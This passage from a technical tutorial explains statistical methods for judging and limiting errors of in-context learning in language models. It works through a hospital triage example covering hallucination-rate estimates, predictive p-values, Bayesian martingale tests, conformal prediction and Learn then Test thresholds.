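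The hallucination rate depends heavily on *ε*. At 0.05, neither label would count as a hallucination here, because even the less likely one has a probability of 10%. The rate would be zero even though the model could not tell the two rules apart. The rate is also zero for the vaguely written report, because both labels are equally likely under either rule, yet half of the answers would be wrong. A low rate therefore means that the model's answers fit the task, but they may still be wrong.

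A language model doesn't provide a list of possible tasks with their probabilities. The method gets around this by having the model extend the set of examples with imagined cases. With six labelled reports, it works like this:

1. The model generates a seventh report and label to follow the six, then an eighth to follow the seven, and so on.
2. With this extended set in the prompt, the model answers the query many times. The probabilities of those answers determine the threshold.
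3. With only the six real examples in the prompt, the model again answers the query many times. Software counts the answers whose probability under the extended set is below the threshold.
4. Software repeats all this with new imagined cases and averages the results.

If the six reports fit only one rule, every extension should follow it, and the answers will rarely conflict with it. If they fit two rules, some extensions will follow one and some the other, so conflicts will be common. Doob's theorem (1949) justifies this. It implies that, under fairly general conditions, an endless series of cases from a Bayesian model reveals which task produced them, but real extensions have to be much shorter.

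The team first tested the method on noisy curves, using a model trained on such curves. They used 100 imagined cases, 40 repetitions and 2,000 answers per repetition. The estimates were close to the true rate when there were few examples but too low when there were many, which is the more dangerous error for a hospital. The estimates were much closer to an exact calculation of the posterior rate, so part of the error comes from the difference between the posterior rate and the true one.

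They then tested Llama-2 7B on six text datasets, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt but only five imagined cases. At *ε* = 0.75, the estimate tracked the actual error rate for film reviews, news topics, and subjective versus objective sentences. It did not track the error rate for medical question pairs or for two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, and the model was close to guessing on those three tasks.

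Jesson and colleagues explain that the method assumes the model approximates the right Bayesian predictions, and that this assumption fails on tasks the model cannot perform. That is reasonable, but it means the estimate is least dependable where a warning would be most useful. On all six datasets, the estimate did predict how often the model's answers would look improbable once the prompt contained more real examples. It seems to measure how settled the model's answers are, even when they are wrong.

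### The generative predictive p-value

The hallucination rate applies to a single query. In their paper on in-context learning problems, Jesson and colleagues test the whole combination of model, examples and task. They start from the *posterior predictive check*, which compares real data with data generated from a fitted Bayesian model. In their version, the real data are held-out examples, which the model has not seen.

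The comparison uses a *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. The loss is high when the text is surprising to the model. If held-out reports are much more surprising than reports the model generates itself, the model probably doesn't suit the task. The *generative predictive p-value* is

$$p = \iint \mathbb{1}\{g(R, S_N) \ge g(T, S_N)\}\; dP(R \mid S_N)\; dP(S_N \mid S)$$

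where *S_N* is the extended set of examples, *R* a generated set, *T* the held-out set and *g* the loss. Suppose the hospital has six examples in the prompt and holds out another six:

1. The model extends the six examples with ten imagined ones, which makes 16.
2. With those 16 in the prompt, it generates six new labelled reports, each independently of the others.
3. Software computes the loss on the six generated reports and on the six held-out ones, again with the 16 in the prompt.
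4. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the generated reports had at least as high a loss as the held-out ones.

Here are ten invented repetitions. The loss on the held-out reports varies because the imagined examples differ each time.

| Repetition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated reports | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
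| Held-out reports | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The generated reports have the higher loss only in the second repetition, so the p-value is 0.1. The hospital rejects the model if the p-value is below a level it chose beforehand. It would reject this model at a level of 0.2 but not at 0.05.

Ten repetitions are too few for a level of 0.05, because the p-value can only move in steps of 0.1. Jesson and colleagues used 20 in their text experiments. With 20, a test at either 0.01 or 0.05 rejects the model only if the held-out loss is higher every time. A model with an exact p-value of 0.02 would not be rejected in about a third of such tests.

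The paper proves that the p-value would equal the one from an ordinary posterior predictive check if the extensions were infinitely long. The proof requires the model to be Bayesian and different tasks to produce different distributions of data. The paper leaves the size of the error from shorter extensions to future work.

### Why one loss detects a shortage of examples

The loss in these steps is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which the software computes with the extended set in the prompt. An alternative, the negative log marginal likelihood (NLML), takes less computation because it uses only the real examples and skips the first step. With six examples and 20 repetitions, the model generates 320 reports for the NLL and 120 for the NLML.

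An example from the paper shows the benefit of the extra computation. Two models predict a held-out number, which is actually 0.5, and both predictions are a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first model spreads its probability over different tasks, each of which would fix the number to within about 0.01. The second model puts almost all its probability on one task, but that task is itself noisy.

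The NLML depends only on the overall predictions, which are the same for both models, so both have a p-value of 0.62. With the NLL and ideal extensions, each extension of the first model's examples determines one narrow task, perhaps one where the number is about −0.8. A value of 0.5 is then almost impossible, and the p-value is about 0.006. For the second model, the extensions change almost nothing, so the p-value stays at 0.62.

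The first model needs more examples, which only the NLL test can detect. On tabular data, lower NLL p-values were associated with larger prediction errors, but lower NLML p-values were not. So if a model fails the NLL test but passes the NLML test, a likely cause is too few examples.

### Results on tables, images and text

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could separate tasks a model can do from tasks it cannot. The tables they used had only two columns, an input and a noisy output, and the images were greyscale and only eight pixels wide.

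| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on simple curves | Trained on house numbers | Llama-2 7B |
| Suitable tasks | New curves of a familiar kind | New house numbers | Film reviews, news topics |
| Unsuitable tasks | Curves of an unfamiliar kind | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | Medical question pairs, whether one sentence follows from another |
| Examples | 2–200 | 2–8 | 4–64 |
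| Imagined cases | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| Repetitions | 40 | 100 | 20 |

With the NLL, the test beat a trivial guess on all three kinds of data at every significance level from 0.01 to 0.5. With the NLML, it did too, except on text with few examples and a low level. The NLL version caught more unsuitable tasks but also wrongly rejected more suitable ones. The test was generally most accurate with the NLL at a level of 0.05.

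On tabular data, the NLML test wrongly rejected suitable tasks about as often as the chosen significance level implies, as theory predicts for a held-out check. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that such checks are calibrated under standard conditions, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects a correct model about 5% of the time.

The results differed substantially for a second language model, Gemma-2 9B. On film reviews and medical question pairs, the test using the NLL wrongly rejected too many suitable cases at every level, and the test using the NLML worked much better. A hospital with a third model cannot know in advance which loss to use.

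The text results also have a simpler possible explanation. Both suitable tasks involve a single text and both unsuitable ones involve a pair, so a test that merely detected pairs would have scored perfectly. The hallucination rate showed a similar split, following the error rate on the three datasets with single texts but not on the three with pairs. Neither result shows that the methods can distinguish a suitable way of sorting radiology reports from an unsuitable one.

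Long reports cause a further problem because the loss averages over every token in the report as well as the label. If a report has 200 tokens and its label has one, giving the correct label a probability of 1% instead of 99% raises the average loss by only 0.02, which is smaller than any of the gaps in the invented table. The test could therefore accept a model that predicts the reports' text well but labels them by the wrong rule. Software could compute the loss on the labels alone, but the published results would not apply to that version of the test.

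### The martingale test

Both methods assume that a model can extend its examples without changing what they imply. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this assumption. They used the *martingale property*, which every Bayesian model of exchangeable data has:

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid S) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid S) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1$$

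Here *z* is a possible case and *n* is the number of real examples. On the right-hand side, the model first generates the cases in between, and the probability is an average over everything it might generate. In other words, generating cases must not change the model's predictions on average, because the generated cases add no information about the world.

The hospital's two rules satisfy this condition. After one "not urgent" example, the next emergency patient without bleeding has an 18% chance of being urgent. If the model generates one such patient, it has an 18% chance of choosing "urgent", which would raise the estimate for the following one to 50%, and an 82% chance of choosing "not urgent", which would lower it to 11%. The average estimate is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 11%, which is still 18%.

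If the model's prediction instead rose to 60% or fell to 14%, the average would be 22%, and the prediction would have shifted without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call such a shift an *introspective hallucination*. In their example, a drug company stops a trial of 100 patients halfway through and has a language model generate the other 50. If the property fails, the prediction for a patient can depend on whether the model generates that patient 51st or 100th, even though the order is arbitrary.

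Researchers gave language models real data from a known source, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model that did the same. They checked whether the average of the generated values stayed constant, whether later changes were unrelated to earlier values, and whether the spread between repeated runs shrank at the right rate as the number of real examples grew.

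Given 50 flips of a biased coin, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more flips, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. Given 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed when generating 50 more, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about invented patients, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. In the third check, the uncertainty of Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 fell too slowly as examples were added.

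Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian, and they caution against using it in safety-critical settings where the order of the data should not matter.

### What the failures mean for the other two methods

If the cases a model imagines drift, the extended set may represent a task that the six real examples don't support. The hallucination rate would then use the wrong threshold, and the p-value would compare the held-out reports with the wrong reference. Doob's theorem would no longer justify either method. The NLML version of the p-value is less vulnerable because it doesn't extend the examples.

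In the hallucination-rate paper, Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests of Falck and colleagues "are stringent" and that a Bayesian view is still useful in practice when models don't meet those conditions. They acknowledge that accurate estimates depend on two strong assumptions. The data must have the structure of a Bayesian model, and the language model must closely approximate the Bayesian model's predictions.

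The reply is partly convincing. A method can predict errors well even if its theoretical justification holds only approximately, and Falck and colleagues expected only approximate agreement. They point out that small deviations accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, but only a 10% chance in ten. The text experiments with the two methods used five or ten imagined cases, so deviations should have accumulated less. But the reply depends on the methods being useful, and six text datasets are little evidence of that.

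Short extensions may not be safe either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the prompt. The predictions drifted most over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. These prompts contained no real observations, whereas the coin experiments began with 50, which may have kept the models steady at first. A hospital with six examples is closer to the multiple-choice experiment.

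Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the prompt with a few independently generated answers, or by fine-tuning the model to be consistent. On commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered directly, 50% when it answered repeatedly, and 78% again when five of these seed answers came first. But the seed answers raised its calibration error from 13 to 20 points, so a model can become more consistent while its confidence becomes less accurate.

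### Later evidence on whether models are Bayesian

The most direct defence of the Bayesian view is that the violations are real but barely worsen predictions. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 examples of a two-symbol sequence, the loss was only 0.020 bits above the ideal for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits above it for the 14-billion-parameter version.

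The average excess loss provably has two parts: the excess loss of a prediction averaged over different orders of the examples, and the extra loss from using a single order. The second part comes from how transformers encode position. Small transformers given no position information made the same predictions for every order.

Averaging over example orders is easy to try but may correct few answers. On 1,200 exam questions with eight examples in the prompt, averaging over 16 orders changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference chance could easily explain. Of the 359 questions the model still got wrong, it got 319 wrong in every order.

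This defence doesn't fully answer the objection to the two methods. Chlon and colleagues measured predictions of the next item after given data, whereas the methods depend on long series that the model generates itself. The losses were also small only after many examples, and the hospital has only six. With four possible symbols, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.116 bits from the ideal after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256.

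Studies disagree about what causes the errors in models' updated predictions. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of them to a poor prior and finds the updates consistent with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) found errors in the updates too, in tests that showed up to 100 coin flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Small models often changed their predictions too little, while larger ones often moved theirs too far towards 0 or 1. A poor prior is unlikely to explain this, because its influence should be small after 100 flips.

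Samanta and colleagues also tested triage from patients' messages, in which some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. Larger models were better at recognising these styles, but this did not reliably improve their urgency ratings. The models tended to rate cases of medium urgency too close to the extremes. A hospital should therefore not assume that a model that correctly infers the situation will also choose the right label.

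Training also appears to affect how closely in-context learning matches Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model learns a traveller's preferences over five rounds and recommends one of three flights. Gemma-2 9B agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as expected by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on the traveller's true choices, and 84% after fine-tuning on the ideal recommendations. Whether in-context learning is Bayesian probably depends on the model, its training and the task.

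### Models for tables

Models built for tables suit these methods better in one respect. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN to generate imagined rows and estimate uncertainty from them. It notes that TabPFN's predictions don't depend on the order of the rows, which removes one source of incoherence but leaves others.

Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested whether tabular foundation models give the same answer when a prediction is calculated in two ways. For example, a model can predict a patient's risk without knowing whether the patient smokes, or it can predict the risk for a smoker and for a non-smoker, and the two can be averaged, weighted by the probability that the patient smokes. The results should match. Every model they tested, including versions 2 and 3 of TabPFN, failed this check and a stricter one on every dataset.

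The size of a mismatch puts a lower limit on the error. If the two routes give probabilities for an outcome that differ by 0.2, the combined excess loss of the predictions is at least 0.2², or 0.04 (in units of the natural logarithm). A hospital could calculate this limit for a new patient without knowing the outcome. But the mismatch doesn't show which prediction is wrong, and two matching predictions can both be wrong. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a model is not Bayesian, because the two routes use different columns of the examples and even an ideal predictor may learn different things from them.

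### Using the tests in a hospital

The published results for the hallucination rate and the p-value come from Llama-2 7B (2023), Gemma-2 9B (2024) and small models trained for the experiments. The later studies tested newer models for Bayesian behaviour but did not rerun either method. The leading models of 2026 may produce much better imagined reports, or they may produce worse ones because developers have trained them to answer requests rather than continue a list of examples. Falck and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on coin flips.

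Both methods also require the probabilities of the model's outputs, which many commercial services don't provide. The p-value takes a modest amount of computation, because the hospital runs the test once for each combination of model and prompt. The hallucination rate takes much more, since every new query needs its own estimate. With the settings from the text experiments, each incoming report would require 50 imagined reports and 1,000 sampled answers. Jayasekera and colleagues use shuffling and filtering to push a model towards Bayesian behaviour, which avoids fine-tuning but also adds computation to each query.

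Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is reliable. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that passing a posterior predictive check is not sufficient to validate a model. For example, if one radiologist labelled both the examples and the held-out reports under an out-of-date policy, a model that follows that policy will pass. A model that gives each label a 50% probability will also pass when the labels are pure noise, because it describes the data correctly. Jesson and colleagues count a model as capable if it would succeed with unlimited examples, so a model they call capable may still make many mistakes with only six examples.

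A failed test is more informative, but it doesn't identify the cause. The model may be too weak, the examples may be too few or mislabelled, or the imagined cases may have drifted. Staff should reread the examples and try adding more before replacing the model.

The p-value also requires held-out reports with correct labels, and a hospital that has those can count the model's errors instead. But a model that gets all of six held-out reports right could still have an error rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The p-value might detect a poor fit even with so few reports, so it could help a hospital discard unsuitable models before paying radiologists to label hundreds of reports. Once the hospital has those labels, the miss rate is the better guide.

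Before using the p-value even for this, staff should check that it depends on the labels. They can reverse the labels on the held-out reports, leave the prompt unchanged and run the test again. If the p-value hardly changes, the test is measuring how familiar the reports look and cannot show whether the model sorts them correctly.

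## Decision rules that limit the error rate

A hospital that has settled on a model and a prompt still has to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a radiologist. That depends on what a mistake costs compared with a review. Let *L* be the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of a review, and *p* the probability that the answer is right. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and reviewing costs *c*, so acting is cheaper when

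*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If *L* is 50 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 98%. Acting on an answer that is 99% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for a review. At 95%, the expected loss is 2.5.

The two labels need different thresholds, because a missed haemorrhage is much worse than a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of only 2, the threshold for acting on "urgent" is 50%. The hospital would then act on an "urgent" label at 60% but send a "not urgent" label at 97% to a radiologist.

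The rule also assumes that the radiologist is always right. If radiologists make the same mistake in a share *r* of reviews, a review costs *c* + *rL* on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/*L* − *r*. If *r* is 1%, the threshold is 97%.

The hardest requirement to meet is an accurate *p*, because language models often overstate their confidence. If only 95% of the answers with a stated confidence of 98% or more are right, acting on them costs an average of 2.5 each instead of at most 1. The methods below therefore use confidence only to rank the answers, and set the threshold by counting errors on labelled reports.

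### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means answering only the queries on which the model is most confident. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answer rate and, ideally, the error rate among the remaining answers. However, the error rate may not fall. In the earlier calibration example, the ten answers had confidences from 55% to 97%, and the two wrong ones had confidences of 60% and 90%.

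| Threshold | 55% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Error rate among answers | 20% | 22% | 14% | 20% | 25% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% increases the error rate, because it removes three right answers and keeps the confident mistake. Selection depends on whether right answers rank above wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this ranking, and that developers should train models for it directly.

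Their training method has the model state its confidence in each answer, then ranks a batch of answers by confidence. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, by larger amounts for answers ranked as more confident. In a batch of ten, the amount would be 0.1 for the least confident answer and 2.9 for the most confident. The table compares this method with other training goals for Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining several facts.

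| Training goal | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy of most confident 10% | Accuracy of most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Right answers | 56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and calibration | 5 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Right answers ranked first | 24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained for ranking had much worse calibration than the one trained for calibration, but its most confident answers were right more often. Because of the worse calibration, the hospital would need to correct such a model's stated confidence before using it in the cost formula.

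Luo and colleagues then tried the models on medical exam questions, where each got 57% to 59% right overall. They set a target accuracy of 75%, chose each model's threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. The model trained for ranking answered 38 of the test questions (3.0%) and got 30 of those right (78.9%). The model trained for calibration answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). The comparison is weak because both models answered so few questions. The ranking model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and people would still have to answer the other 97% of the questions.

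### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the usual version. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases that the model has not seen. Suppose the hospital has 19 such reports and wants 90% coverage:

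1. For each report, software computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the scores and picks the one at position (*n* + 1) × 90%, rounded up, where *n* is the number of reports. Here that is the 18th smallest. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For a new report, the set contains every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

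If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 83%, the set contains only "urgent". If the probability is 60%, the set contains both labels, and the hospital defers the report. Some robots similarly ask a person for help when the set contains more than one option.

The guarantee holds because, if the new report is exchangeable with the 19 others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This is true however bad the model is, but with a bad model, most sets will contain both labels, so the hospital will defer most reports.

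The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration reports, a hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

At 90% coverage, more than 10% of the answers the hospital acts on can be wrong. Suppose 80% of reports get a single label and the other 20% get both. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the misses fall on the single labels, and the error rate among those is 10/80, or 12.5%.

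A hospital that mainly fears missing urgent reports can calibrate on urgent reports alone. The guarantee then applies to how often the set for an urgent report includes "urgent". A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 urgent reports, because with fewer, the position in step 2 would be past the end of the list.

For free-text answers, software usually builds the prediction set from several sampled answers. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, a 2026 paper, points out that all of the samples may be wrong. If that happens for 8% of questions, no threshold can give 95% coverage.

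### Versions for in-context learning

The simplest way to combine conformal prediction with in-context learning is to keep the prompt's examples separate from the calibration set. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* for seven tasks that involve picking out the relevant sentences in a document, such as those with personal details in medical notes. Each task had 50 to 340 labelled documents to draw examples from and 100 others for calibration. The model scored every sentence four times, each time with two examples chosen by a different method, and software averaged the scores.

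Coverage was within one percentage point of the target on every task. Each task's figure is an average over 400 random splits of the data, but a hospital has only one calibration set. With 100 cases in that set and a target of 80%, the hospital's coverage would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

When there are few labelled cases, setting some aside for calibration leaves even fewer to use as examples. *Full* conformal prediction uses every case for both purposes. To decide whether "urgent" belongs in the set, software labels the new report "urgent", adds it to the examples and scores them all. If the new report's score is among the highest, "urgent" stays out of the set. The software then repeats this with "not urgent". Ordinary models need retraining for each candidate label, but an in-context model only needs a new input.

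In *From predictions to confidence intervals*, Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to small transformers trained on noisy linear tasks. The answer in these tasks is a number, so they tested a grid of candidate values and formed an interval from those that fit the examples well enough.

In *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, Deng, Park and colleagues (2025) also trained the model to produce small sets. They tested it on identifying which of four radio symbols a distorted signal carried, given 19 labelled signals. Coverage was close to the 90% target, and the sets contained 1.22 symbols on average, 7% fewer than without this training. Each prediction took about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 60 for a method that retrains.

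The full version requires scores that don't depend on the order of the examples, and Deng and colleagues designed their transformer to meet this condition. Ordinary language models don't meet it, so a hospital that uses one should keep a separate calibration set, which works even if the model is sensitive to order.

### Learn then Test

Conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the right label, but the hospital may prefer to limit the errors among the answers it acts on. That error rate can go up as well down when the threshold rises, as it did with the ten answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that allows for this:

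1. Choose an error limit *α*, a failure probability *δ* and a list of thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration answers that pass it and the errors among them. The p-value is the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were *α*.
3. Keep the thresholds with small enough p-values.

A small p-value here counts in favour of the threshold, because such good results would be unlikely if the error rate were above the limit. This differs from the tests of whether a model suits a task, where a small p-value counted against the model.

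Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by requiring each p-value to be below *δ* divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. It starts with the threshold that seems safest, compares each p-value with *δ* itself, and stops at the first failure. The hospital must fix the order without looking at the calibration data.

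With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every threshold that the method keeps has a true error rate of at most *α*. The hospital can therefore choose any of them, even if it uses the same calibration data to choose. If no threshold passes, the hospital should not let the model act alone.

### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Suppose the hospital wants to leave some reports in the ordinary queue without an immediate check. The model may queue a report only when its probability for "not urgent" reaches a threshold, and a radiologist checks all other reports immediately. An error is an urgent report left in the queue. With *L* = 50 and *c* = 1, queuing a report is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 2%, so the hospital sets *α* at 2%. It also sets *δ* at 5%.

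Radiologists label 1,000 recent reports, none of which are in the prompt, and find 130 urgent ones. The staff have decided to test five thresholds, from the strictest down. These results are invented:

| Threshold | Reports queued | Urgent among them | p-value | Upper limit on error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 220 | 0 | 0.012 | 1.4% | 780 |
| 99% | 410 | 2 | 0.011 | 1.5% | 690 |
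| 98% | 560 | 4 | 0.013 | 1.6% | 640 |
| 95% | 690 | 7 | 0.034 | 1.9% | 660 |
| 90% | 770 | 12 | 0.23 | 2.5% | 830 |

The upper limit is the highest error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. The total loss is 1 for each report that a radiologist checks and 50 for each error, so checking every report would give a loss of 1,000.

The first four thresholds pass and the last fails. At the 95% threshold, the hospital queues 69% of reports and defers the rest. It can then claim with 95% confidence that at most 2% of queued reports are urgent.

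But 98% would be slightly cheaper. Lowering the threshold from 98% to 95% queues another 130 reports, three of them urgent. That saves 130 in reviews and adds 150 in errors. The average error rate stays under 2% even though these extra reports have a rate of 2.3%. (The difference in total cost is less than half the cost of one error, so these data hardly favour either threshold.)

At the 95% threshold, the error rate among queued reports is low but the miss rate is high, because the seven errors are 5.4% of all urgent reports. If the hospital also wants to miss fewer than 5% of urgent reports, it can test both limits at each threshold and use the larger of the two p-values, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. The 98% threshold fails, with four misses in 130 urgent reports and a p-value of 0.22, but the 99% threshold passes, with two misses and a p-value of 0.04. The hospital would then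 queue 41% of its reports at a total cost of 690, which seems acceptable for a limit on missed haemorrhages.

### How many cases an error claim needs

A test with no errors at all can still support only a modest claim. If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 5%, that chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So 59 cases without an error are just enough to claim "below 5%" with 95% confidence. Claiming "below 1%" takes 299. Errors in the test increase the number of cases needed:

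| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A limit on the error rate for one kind of case has to be tested on cases of that kind. To claim a miss rate below 1% on urgent reports, the hospital needs 299 urgent reports without a miss. If 13% of reports are urgent, it has to label about 2,300 reports to find that many. Several reports on one patient are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of reports on different patients.

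These are also minimum numbers, and a good system will often fail such a small test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If it makes one, the staff cannot keep drawing new batches of 299 until one is clean, because a system with a 1% error rate would eventually pass too. They should decide in advance on a larger test that allows a few errors.

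### Limiting the harm from bad examples

All these rules treat the prompt as fixed, but if users supply their own examples, some prompts will contain mistakes. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits how much worse the answers can be than zero-shot answers. One of its motivating cases is a busy nurse who labels a non-urgent example as urgent.

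For each case, they define the loss as

loss = error with the supplied context − error of the zero-shot answer

For a classification task, the loss is +1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The hospital chooses a limit *ε* for the average loss. With *ε* = 0.05, the error rate with context may be at most five percentage points above the zero-shot rate.

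The method relies on what Halawi and colleagues call overthinking, where wrong examples reduce accuracy mostly in a model's later layers. The software converts the output of each layer in the second half of the model into an answer and a confidence score. It stops at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold and returns that layer's answer. If no layer reaches the threshold, the software discards the context and returns the zero-shot answer.

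Learn then Test chooses the threshold, but its standard p-values require losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work had replaced negative losses with zero. Suppose that in 100 cases the context corrects 12 answers and spoils 8. The average loss is −0.04, an improvement, but after the replacement it is 0.08, which is over the limit *ε* of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead keep the benefit of good examples in the calculation by adding 1 to every loss and halving the result. They do the same to *ε*, so 0.05 becomes 0.525.

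The tests covered four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. Half of the prompts had correct labels and half had shuffled ones. The average loss stayed within the limit for every model and task. With *ε* = 0.05, the models ran 53% fewer layers on average than they did with negative losses set to zero.

They also tested an older model, T5-Large, on questions with either helpful or misleading passages. It fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. In the misleading cases where it fell back, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time. The fallback therefore tends to be used when it helps, but the model still used the passage in 97% of the misleading cases.

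The guarantee covers only the average over good and bad prompts. If half of the prompts are bad, and good examples lower the error rate by 14 points while bad ones raise it by 22, the average loss is 0.04. This meets the limit, although users with bad prompts get much worse answers. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for harmful context alone.

The limit is also relative to the zero-shot model. If that model mislabels 30% of reports because it lacks the hospital's rules, the guarantee allows 35%. The hospital needs a separate limit on the error rate itself.

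Commercial services rarely give access to a model's layers, so the hospital could use a simpler version. It keeps the answer the model gives with examples in the prompt if the model's confidence in that answer reaches a threshold, and otherwise uses the zero-shot answer. Learn then Test can choose this threshold too, but nobody has shown that the simpler version works as well.

### Agreement between runs or models

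A popular shortcut is to act only when several models, or several runs of one model, agree, but this doesn't catch the errors they share. Models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, and runs of one model share its weights and any wrong example in the prompt. If three models each mislabel 10% of reports independently, all three will be wrong on only 0.1%, but if an out-of-date protocol misleads all three on the same 5% of reports, they will agree on the wrong label for those reports.

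Varying the examples seems more useful than repeating the same prompt. Huang, Lin and colleagues averaged four scores, each based on differently chosen examples, and compared the result with an average of four scores that differed only in the randomness of the model's output. The varied examples did better in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other four showed no clear difference. However, voting after calibration can break the coverage guarantee. A majority vote between four conformal sets gave coverage below the target, even though each set had been calibrated.

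Agreement can still serve as a confidence score. Angelopoulos and Bates treat the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty that calibration can make rigorous. The hospital could run the model ten times, use the share of runs that agree as the score, and choose the threshold with Learn then Test, so that the guarantee comes from the labelled reports.

### What breaks the guarantees

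Every guarantee in this section depends on future reports resembling the calibration reports. Suppose the hospital moves the system with the 95% threshold to an emergency department where 40% of reports are urgent instead of 13%. Even if the model handles each kind of report as before, the share of urgent reports in the queue rises from 1.0% to 4.4%, more than twice the limit.

Some shifts reduce coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that coverage fell from 89.7% to 88.4% when a method calibrated on one collection of texts was applied to another. Recalibration raised it to 90.1%. The size of such a drop is hard to predict, so the hospital should regularly have radiologists label a random sample of queued reports.

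If the mix of reports changes but similar reports still deserve the same label, the hospital can give more weight to calibration reports of the kinds that have become more common. If the definition of "urgent" changes, the old labels are wrong and the hospital needs new ones.

Changing the examples also ends the guarantee, because it changes the confidence of every answer. But software may still choose different examples for each query, as long as the archive and the selection method stay fixed. Staff need to calibrate again when they add reports to the archive, rewrite the protocol, or switch to a new version of the model.

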